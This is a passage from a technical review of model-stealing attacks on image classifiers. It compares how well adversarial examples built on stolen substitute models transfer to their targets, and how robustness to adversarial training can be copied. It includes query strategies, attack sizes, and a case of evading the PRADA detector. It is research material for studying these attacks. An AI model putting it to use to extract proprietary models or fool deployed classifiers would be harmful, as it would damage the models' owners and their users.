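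Shi and colleagues also compare their attack with Papernot's at 150,000 label-only queries. Under I-FGSM, the diffusion-based attack had 70.72% targeted and 70.79% non-targeted success, compared with 3.19% and 10.76% for Papernot's. So gradient queries, which led in targeted transferability on traffic signs, did not lead in this comparison. But the diffusion-based substitute had already trained on 200,000 generated images, which probably accounts for much of the gap. The experiment also did not include random-target queries, which did best on traffic signs.

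Even on digits, training the substitute for more rounds helped Papernot and colleagues only with smaller perturbations. Transferability rose by 3% to 9% at sizes up to 0.3 and fell by less than 1% at 0.4 and above. With large enough perturbations, adversarial examples from a worse substitute evidently transfer about as well as those from a better one.

### The attack size

A larger ε makes up for poor alignment. In the first-order estimate, the effect on the target is proportional to ε · (2a − 1). If ε = 0.05 is enough to fool the target with perfect sign agreement (a = 1), an attacker needs ε = 0.25 when a = 0.6 and ε = 0.5 when a = 0.55.

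The digit results roughly fit this pattern. When Papernot and colleagues doubled ε from 0.25 to 0.5, transferability rose from about 22% to 85% with the same substitute, so none of the increase came from a better copy. Adversarial examples with ε below 0.3 transferred better on traffic signs than on digits, but the pixel scales differed, so the ε values are not strictly comparable.

Very large attack sizes make the score almost meaningless. With pixel values from 0 to 1, ε = 0.5 can turn any image uniform grey, leaving no digit for a classifier to recognise. Papernot and colleagues found little gain above 0.4 and advise against going higher because people would notice the change.

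A target that guessed at random among ten equally common classes would be wrong 90% of the time. In the CIFAR-10 results of Zhao and colleagues, adversarial examples from all four substitutes fooled the target 86% to 90% of the time at ε = 0.15, which is about the error rate of guessing. At ε = 0.06, the rates ranged from 51% to 83%. Comparing substitutes therefore requires a perturbation small enough that a good substitute does not succeed nearly every time. Rates well above 90%, such as those for Amazon's model, mean that the perturbation pushes the target away from the true class more reliably than random guessing would.

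Attackers can also concentrate the same total change in fewer pixels. Papernot and colleagues tested a method that picks the pixels with the most influence on a chosen class and changes each by the full brightness range. Average transferability across their substitutes was 14.70% when the method changed 7.14% of the pixels and 55.53% when it changed 28.57%. For the same total change, this method and FGSM transferred about equally well, though which one did better varied by substitute.

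### The substitute's architecture

Papernot and colleagues conclude that the substitute's architecture has a "limited impact" on transferability, while Juuti and colleagues conclude that matching the target's architecture improves it. Juuti and colleagues trained five digit classifiers of increasing complexity as targets and attacked each with substitutes of all five architectures, using seven rounds of non-targeted FGSM queries. The two simplest architectures have one and two layers, none of them convolutional. The other three have one, two and three convolutional layers, respectively, followed by two non-convolutional layers.

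The paper gives the transferability for each matched pair and the relative change from that value for every other pair. The table converts these figures into percentages of I-FGSM examples that fooled the target.

| Target | 1-layer substitute | 2-layer | 3-layer | 4-layer | 5-layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | **99.4** | 98.7 | 64.8 | 53.0 | 61.2 |
| 2 layers | 19.4 | **64.6** | 17.1 | 15.8 | 25.2 |
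| 3 layers | 11.6 | 11.8 | **78.4** | 39.7 | 36.9 |
| 4 layers | 10.1 | 15.2 | 27.3 | **36.3** | 36.2 |
| 5 layers | 5.0 | 5.1 | 10.9 | 16.8 | **15.5** |

Of the 20 mismatched pairs, 19 did worse than the matched pair for the same target. Juuti and colleagues call nearly all of these decreases significant, but two are smaller than one point and cannot be distinguished from chance. The 4-layer and 5-layer architectures are practically interchangeable. The large decreases come mostly from attacking a convolutional target with a non-convolutional substitute, and from almost any mismatch with the 2-layer and 3-layer targets.

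Papernot and colleagues' results show the same pattern. Their target had two convolutional layers, and at ε = 0.4 the matching substitute reached 75.74% transferability. Of the other eight substitutes, the five with at least one convolutional layer had 13% to 19% lower transferability in relative terms, and the three without any had 28% to 43% lower. The papers differ mainly in how they describe a drop of this size.

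Attack size may explain why the losses were milder in Papernot's experiment. Juuti and colleagues used an ε of about 0.25, where alignment matters more. As ε grew in Papernot's test, all the mismatched substitutes levelled off between 72.24% and 80.21%, so results at the largest perturbations alone would show little effect of architecture. Juuti and colleagues also scored with I-FGSM, which follows the substitute's gradients more closely than a single step does and may depend more on its architecture.

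Transfer depends at least as much on the target as on whether the substitute shares its architecture. Adversarial examples from every substitute fooled the 1-layer target more than half the time, but no substitute's examples fooled the 5-layer target more than 17% of the time, even when the architectures matched. A high transfer rate can therefore mean that the substitute is good or that the target is easy to fool, as Amazon's logistic regression was.

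In the same experiment, fidelity was nearly always good when the substitute was at least as complex as the target, and poor when it was simpler. A thief who wants fidelity but doesn't know the target's architecture can therefore choose a large network, though this may reduce transferability. Against the 3-layer target, moving from the matching substitute to the 5-layer one cut transferability from 78.4% to 36.9%.

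### How experimenters score transferability

The gap between FGSM and I-FGSM scores on the same digit substitutes shows how much the choice of scoring attack matters. The full comparison by Juuti and colleagues also includes random changes of the same size, with means and standard deviations over ten sets of seeds:

| Perturbation | Non-targeted | Targeted |
|---|---|---|
| Random changes | 7.5% ± 2.7 | 1.0% ± 0.4 |
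| FGSM | 24.4% ± 5.9 | 8.3% ± 2.0 |
| I-FGSM | 57.4% ± 7.1 | 12.2% ± 2.3 |
| I-FGSM with momentum | 40.6% ± 8.4 | 17.0% ± 4.3 |

The random row is a useful baseline that few papers report. It shows that noise of the same size would have produced about 7 of FGSM's 24 points.

The scoring attack also varies between papers. Of the 12 that Oliynyk and colleagues reviewed, eight used FGSM, seven used PGD, and some used both. The maximum perturbation ranged from 0.01 to 0.90, and several papers used only one size, such as 0.03, 0.2, 0.25 or 0.5. The review may understate the variety, because it lists the paper by Juuti and colleagues under FGSM alone, but most of that paper's results use iterated versions.

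Papers also differ in which examples they count when measuring transferability. Suppose an attacker perturbs 100 images. The substitute misclassifies 80 of them, and the target misclassifies 40 of those 80 and 5 of the other 20. Transferability is 45% if all perturbed images count and 50% if only those that fooled the substitute count. Papernot and colleagues count all perturbed images. Shi and colleagues define transferability over only the examples that fool the substitute, but calculate their success rates over all the examples they created. They create non-targeted examples only from images that the model originally classified correctly. The two rules give nearly the same result when the attack almost always fools the substitute, as in the traffic-sign experiments, where Papernot and colleagues report success rates above 98% on the substitutes. The results can differ widely when perturbations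 are small.

How much a score matters in practice depends on how many times the attacker can try. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability T, the attacker needs 1/T attempts on average, a formula Shi and colleagues also use. This gives 4.1 attempts at 24.4% and 1.7 at 57.4%. However, attempts on the same image are unlikely to be independent, because many perturbations will fail on an image far from the target's decision boundary. The hardest images therefore probably need more attempts than the formula predicts.

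Oliynyk and colleagues recommend using benchmarks and stronger attacks from research on adversarial examples, and reporting accuracy and fidelity alongside transferability. They regard transferability as a valid measure of how similar two models are near their decision boundaries, but the results across targets limit that interpretation. Matched substitutes scored 99.4% for the 1-layer target and 15.5% for the 5-layer target, which need not mean that the first pair's boundaries were six times as similar. Comparing substitutes of the same target, with the same test images and several attack sizes, avoids this problem.

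## Targets trained to resist adversarial examples

Adversarial training teaches a classifier to ignore small perturbations. This makes perturbed queries less informative in one way, but it also gives a thief a second thing to copy, the classifier's resistance to adversarial examples, which takes a lot of compute to produce.

### Labels inside the training radius

In the form that Mądry and colleagues proposed, the owner looks for weights θ that minimise the average over the training images of

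max L(θ, x + δ, y), over all changes δ with no entry larger than r

Here r is the *training radius*, the largest change per pixel that the owner prepares for. For each batch of images, the owner runs PGD on the current network to find a harmful change δ, then adjusts the weights so that the network assigns the altered image its true class. (A thief instead trains on whatever label the target gives.) The decision boundary moves away from the training images until most of them are more than r from it.

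A query with λ below r therefore usually gets the same label as the image it came from. Suppose the target assigns label A to every point within 0.3 of (0.6, 0.5) in each coordinate. It then labels the FGSM queries with λ = 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 as A, although the two-feature substitute from the earlier sections predicts B for the last one. The attacker learns only that the boundary is further away than the substitute predicted.

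*Data-Free Hard-Label Robustness Stealing Attack* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports that PGD examples with r = 8/255 lowered a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy by 31 percentage points when they were built on the classifier itself, but by only 9 to 15 points when they were built on copies from three earlier attacks. If a thief's queries have about the same effect as the examples built on copies, the flip rate is roughly 0.1, and each label carries about 0.47 bits.

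Even at such a low flip rate, the substitute can learn quickly at first, and it can pick up the target's resistance as retraining pushes its boundary outward. Once the substitute is as stable as the target, a step shorter than the training radius r seldom crosses the substitute's boundary, and the attacker can predict the label the target will return. The attacker then needs a step size λ larger than r to find the target's boundary. Several rounds of smaller steps also work, because the training radius applies around natural images, not around images the attacker has already perturbed.

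### An early test on digits

Papernot and colleagues tried their 2016 attack on adversarially trained digit classifiers. Google's service did not let them generate new adversarial examples at every training step, so they added them infrequently in large batches. The resulting classifier misclassified 8.75% of ordinary test digits and, after a six-round attack, 100% of the adversarial examples.

They then trained a classifier on their own machine, generating new FGSM examples after every batch. The table shows FGSM's success rate for examples built on the target itself and for examples built on a substitute.

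| Training radius r | Attack size ε | Built on the target | Built on the substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.3 | 10.12% | 38.54% |
| 0.15 | 0.4 | 43.29% | 71.25% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.91% | 1.31% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 29.56% | 10.30% |

With r = 0.15, adversarial examples built from the substitute's gradients worked better against the target than those built from the target's own. Papernot and colleagues call this *gradient masking*. Training had made the target's gradients near natural images useless to an attacker but had left the decision boundary close enough to cross. The substitute had no such training, so its gradients remained useful. The researchers saw the same pattern with defensive distillation, which retrains a network on another network's probabilities. Distillation stopped FGSM examples built on the target but not those built on a substitute.

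With r = 0.3, transfer nearly disappeared at an attack size of 0.3 and stayed low at 0.4. Papernot and colleagues give no fidelity for these substitutes, so we can't tell from the table whether the queries produced worse substitutes or the target resisted good adversarial examples.

These results are mainly of historical interest. The target was a small digit network, and FGSM was used both to train it and to attack it. An iterated attack might have done better, as it did against the undefended digit classifiers that Juuti and colleagues tested. A radius of 0.3 is possible only because digits stay legible when every pixel changes that much. The later studies on CIFAR-10 use 8/255, about 0.03.

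### Copying robustness

*Robust accuracy* is the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly after an attacker who knows its weights has perturbed them. It measures how well the copy resists attack, not transferability. In *Extracting Robust Models with Uncertain Examples*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2023) made robustness a goal of model stealing. They argue that robust models are worth stealing because they take much more data and computing to train than ordinary models.

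Their main target was a ResNet-18 network trained with PGD on CIFAR-10. The attacker had 5,000 images from the CIFAR-10 test set, and the substitute was a ResNet-18 pre-trained on a different set of photographs. They compared four approaches:

- querying with natural images, changed only by ordinary augmentation such as flips and rotations;
- querying with adversarial examples, which they made by Papernot's augmentation;
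- extracting a substitute first and then training it adversarially;
- querying with what they call *uncertain examples*.

An uncertain example is an image to which the substitute gives nearly equal probabilities for all classes. It is δ-uncertain if the largest and smallest probabilities differ by at most δ. With three classes and probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, the difference is 0.15, so the image is δ-uncertain for any δ of at least 0.15. Li and colleagues believe adversarial examples reduce accuracy because the substitute assigns them to a class too confidently, so they wanted queries near the boundary that it does not confidently assign to any class.

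To make one, the attacker adds random noise to a natural image and takes ten PGD steps of 2/255 within a total change of 8/255:

xʲ⁺¹ = Π( xʲ − η · sign(∇ₓ KL(p ‖ u)) )

Here p is the substitute's list of probabilities, u assigns probability 1/K to each of the K classes, and η is the step length. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two lists are the same. The text describes minimising this divergence, but the printed algorithm has a plus sign, which would make the substitute more certain about the image. The target then labels the resulting image, and the substitute trains on that label.

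The next table gives percentage accuracy on unaltered images (clean accuracy) and against 20-step PGD at 8/255 (robust accuracy). "Best" is the training epoch with the highest robust accuracy, and "last" is the end of the attack.

| Attack | Clean, best | Robust, best | Clean, last | Robust, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural images | 58.74 | 5.26 | 74.12 | 3.22 |
| Papernot's augmentation | 64.20 | 16.48 | 63.96 | 13.24 |
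| Natural images, then adversarial training | 63.54 | 30.38 | 68.58 | 23.41 |
| Papernot's augmentation, then adversarial training | 61.96 | 32.92 | 68.00 | 24.62 |
| Uncertain examples | 71.24 | 29.88 | 71.50 | 29.76 |

(The target had 82.92% clean and 51.62% robust accuracy. It returned only labels in the three attacks without adversarial training of the substitute.)

The copy trained on natural images gained almost none of the target's robustness, which makes sense because the labels for those images don't show how the target's predictions respond when an image changes. Fidelity does not reveal this, since at the end of the attack it was 81.58% with natural images and 82.34% with uncertain examples, although robust accuracy differed by more than 26 points.

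Papernot's augmentation copied some robustness but lowered clean accuracy. The attack by Yu and colleagues copied hardly any robustness. Li and colleagues attribute this to the attack generating all its adversarial examples once, in advance, so that few of them transferred to the target.

Li and colleagues conclude that uncertain examples give higher clean accuracy and robustness than adversarially training an extracted substitute. Their results support this for clean accuracy and for robustness at the last epoch. At the best epoch, however, both adversarially trained substitutes in their table were more robust, by 0.5 and 3.0 points. An attacker can find a good epoch by attacking the substitute on a few hundred held-out images, so the advantage at the last epoch matters less than it seems.

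The attacker perturbs every image again in each epoch and needs new labels, so training the best substitute with 5,000 images took about 500,000 queries. Adversarial training of the substitute needs no further queries, because each altered image keeps its old label.

Pre-training mattered a great deal here too. Without it, extraction with uncertain examples reached only 60.84% clean and 21.56% robust accuracy. Adding another 5,000 images from STL-10 raised these figures to 74.46% and 34.26%, so natural images remained valuable even with this many queries. PRADA, which detects attacks from the distances between queries, needed 6,180 queries to detect uncertain examples and missed them when the attacker also applied random augmentation.

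### PGD queries and high-entropy queries

Yuan and colleagues compared PGD queries with uncertain examples and with their own *high-entropy examples*. They made the latter by taking signed steps that raise the entropy of the substitute's probabilities, with no limit on the total change. The target was an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier that returned only labels. They ran the comparison once with 5,000 images from CIFAR-100 and once with images from a generator trained during the attack without natural data. Figures are percentages, and robust accuracy is again measured by PGD.

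| Attack | CIFAR-100 images: clean | Robust | Generated images: clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unperturbed queries, adversarial training of the substitute | 34.22 | 22.58 | 36.15 | 11.87 |
| PGD examples | 34.76 | 20.32 | 67.78 | 28.20 |
| Uncertain examples | 43.98 | 15.78 | 74.24 | 35.00 |
| High-entropy examples | 49.38 | 19.60 | 77.86 | 40.07 |

PGD queries gave lower clean accuracy than uncertain examples in both settings. Compared with uncertain examples, they made the stolen model more robust with the CIFAR-100 images and less robust with generated ones. The uncertain examples also did much worse here than in the original paper, where 5,000 CIFAR-100 images gave 59.82% clean and 20.42% robust accuracy. Some setting must have differed, perhaps the pre-training.

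Yuan and colleagues say that high-entropy examples work better because a uniform target pushes images toward the junction of all the classes, while entropy lets them settle between a few similar ones. But the two objectives are the same as written:

KL(p ‖ u) = Σᵢ pᵢ · log(pᵢ / (1/K)) = log K − H(p)

H(p) is the entropy of p, and log K is constant, so lowering the divergence and raising the entropy give identical steps. The explanation could hold if the program computed KL(u ‖ p) instead, which heavily penalises any class with a probability near zero.

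Removing the limit on the perturbation probably matters more than changing the objective. In a test with a MobileNet substitute, restoring the limit cut robust accuracy from 18.98% to 15.90%, while restoring the original objective cut it only to 18.26%. In the attack with generated images, ten steps of 0.03 can change a pixel by up to 0.3, almost ten times the usual training radius of 8/255. This fits the expectation that queries must leave the training radius to find the target's boundary. However, Yuan and colleagues do not report how much results vary between runs.

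The 77.86% copy took 38.4 million queries, which would have cost $19,200 at Google's minimum price in 2016. Halving the number of queries lowered clean accuracy by 2 to 4 points and robust accuracy, measured with a stronger set of attacks, by 3 to 5 points.

### Fidelity to robust and ordinary targets

Adversarial training might also make a target easier to copy in the usual sense. Khaled, Nicolescu and Gohring de Magalhães (2022) tested this in *Careful What You Wish For* using Knockoff Nets, which queries the target with unrelated public photographs. Their results apply to natural queries and targets that return probabilities, not to gradient-based queries answered with labels. For SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, they copied one ordinary target and eight adversarially trained ones, and measured fidelity in percent.

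| Queries | Ordinary target | Adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 57.50 | 59.73 to 65.83 |
| 25,000 | 72.01 | 72.62 to 78.74 |
| 50,000 | 84.84 | 84.62 to 87.37 |

The robust targets were easier to copy at small query budgets, with fidelity up to 8.3 points higher, but most of the difference had disappeared by 50,000 queries. Khaled and colleagues claim up to 1.2 times the fidelity with less than three quarters of the queries, but the largest fidelity ratio in these figures is 1.14. By linear interpolation between budgets, the best robust targets would reach the ordinary target's 25,000-query fidelity at about 20,600 queries, or 18% fewer. Two of the eight targets have identical results at both 15,000 and 25,000 queries, which looks like a transcription error.

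These targets may not have been very robust in the first place. Khaled and colleagues generated adversarial examples from a finished network, added them to the training set and retrained, without making new ones as the weights changed. This resembles the method that failed completely on Google's service. The targets' clean accuracy also did not fall, although adversarial training usually lowers it.

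They also report that robustness is "transferable" through extraction, meaning that copies of robust targets resist adversarial examples. They did not test whether examples built on the copy fool the target, which is what transferability usually means. Their discussion describes the test examples as crafted against the target, so a copy may resist them only because they transfer badly. That would explain why natural queries seemed to copy robustness here but not in the experiments of Li and colleagues, where the attack used the copy's own gradients.

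### Robust models as sources of adversarial examples

A robust copy may be a better tool for fooling the target. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) adversarially trained 36 kinds of network on ImageNet with a radius of 2/255 and compared them with ordinary versions. They built non-targeted adversarial examples of size 16/255 on both versions of four small networks and tested them on eight larger ones. The attack was iterative and averaged gradients along a path from a black image to the photograph. The table gives the share of examples that the target misclassified.

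| Source | Ordinary target | Robust target |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 67.12% | 51.91% |
| Robust | 73.42% | 86.84% |

Robust sources did better than ordinary ones, by 6 points against ordinary targets and 35 points against robust targets. The rates for robust targets include errors that the perturbations didn't cause, since the robust convolutional networks misclassified 31% to 43% of unaltered photographs. Awad and colleagues suggest that robust networks rely on the same large-scale features, such as an animal's head and legs, so a perturbation that disrupts these features in one network also disrupts them in others.

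An attack size of 16/255 is eight times the training radius, so the experiment provides little evidence about perturbations the targets were trained to resist. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) reports that recent work on transfer has moved from 16/255 to 8/255 and even 4/255 because the larger size has become relatively easy for strong attacks.

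The sources also learned from the true labels of a large public dataset, without querying any target. A stolen copy has less data and usually inherits only part of the target's robustness. Yuan and colleagues tested such copies more directly. At a perturbation size of 8/255, the same radius used to train the target, PGD examples built on their robust copy succeeded against the target 24.59% of the time, compared with 9.06% to 14.52% for copies from three extraction attacks that aimed only at accuracy. Examples built on the target itself succeeded 31.25% of the time. Copying robustness therefore improved transfer considerably, but the target still resisted most of the examples.

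Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023) found in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* that adversarially training a substitute with a small radius made its examples transfer better to ordinary targets, while a large radius made them transfer worse. They attribute this to two opposing effects. Adversarial training makes the substitute smoother, so its gradient changes less from one point to the next, but it also makes that gradient less similar to the target's. The radius of 2/255 used by Awad and colleagues may be small enough for the gain in smoothness to outweigh the loss of similarity.

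However, an attacker cannot get a robust substitute just by copying an ordinary target. When Li et al. used uncertain examples to copy one, the copy was as easy to fool as the original. The attacker would have to train the substitute adversarially, with a small perturbation radius, which needs no extra queries. But Zhang et al. and Awad et al. used substitutes trained on full datasets, and adversarial training on a few thousand stolen labels may not improve transfer in the same way.
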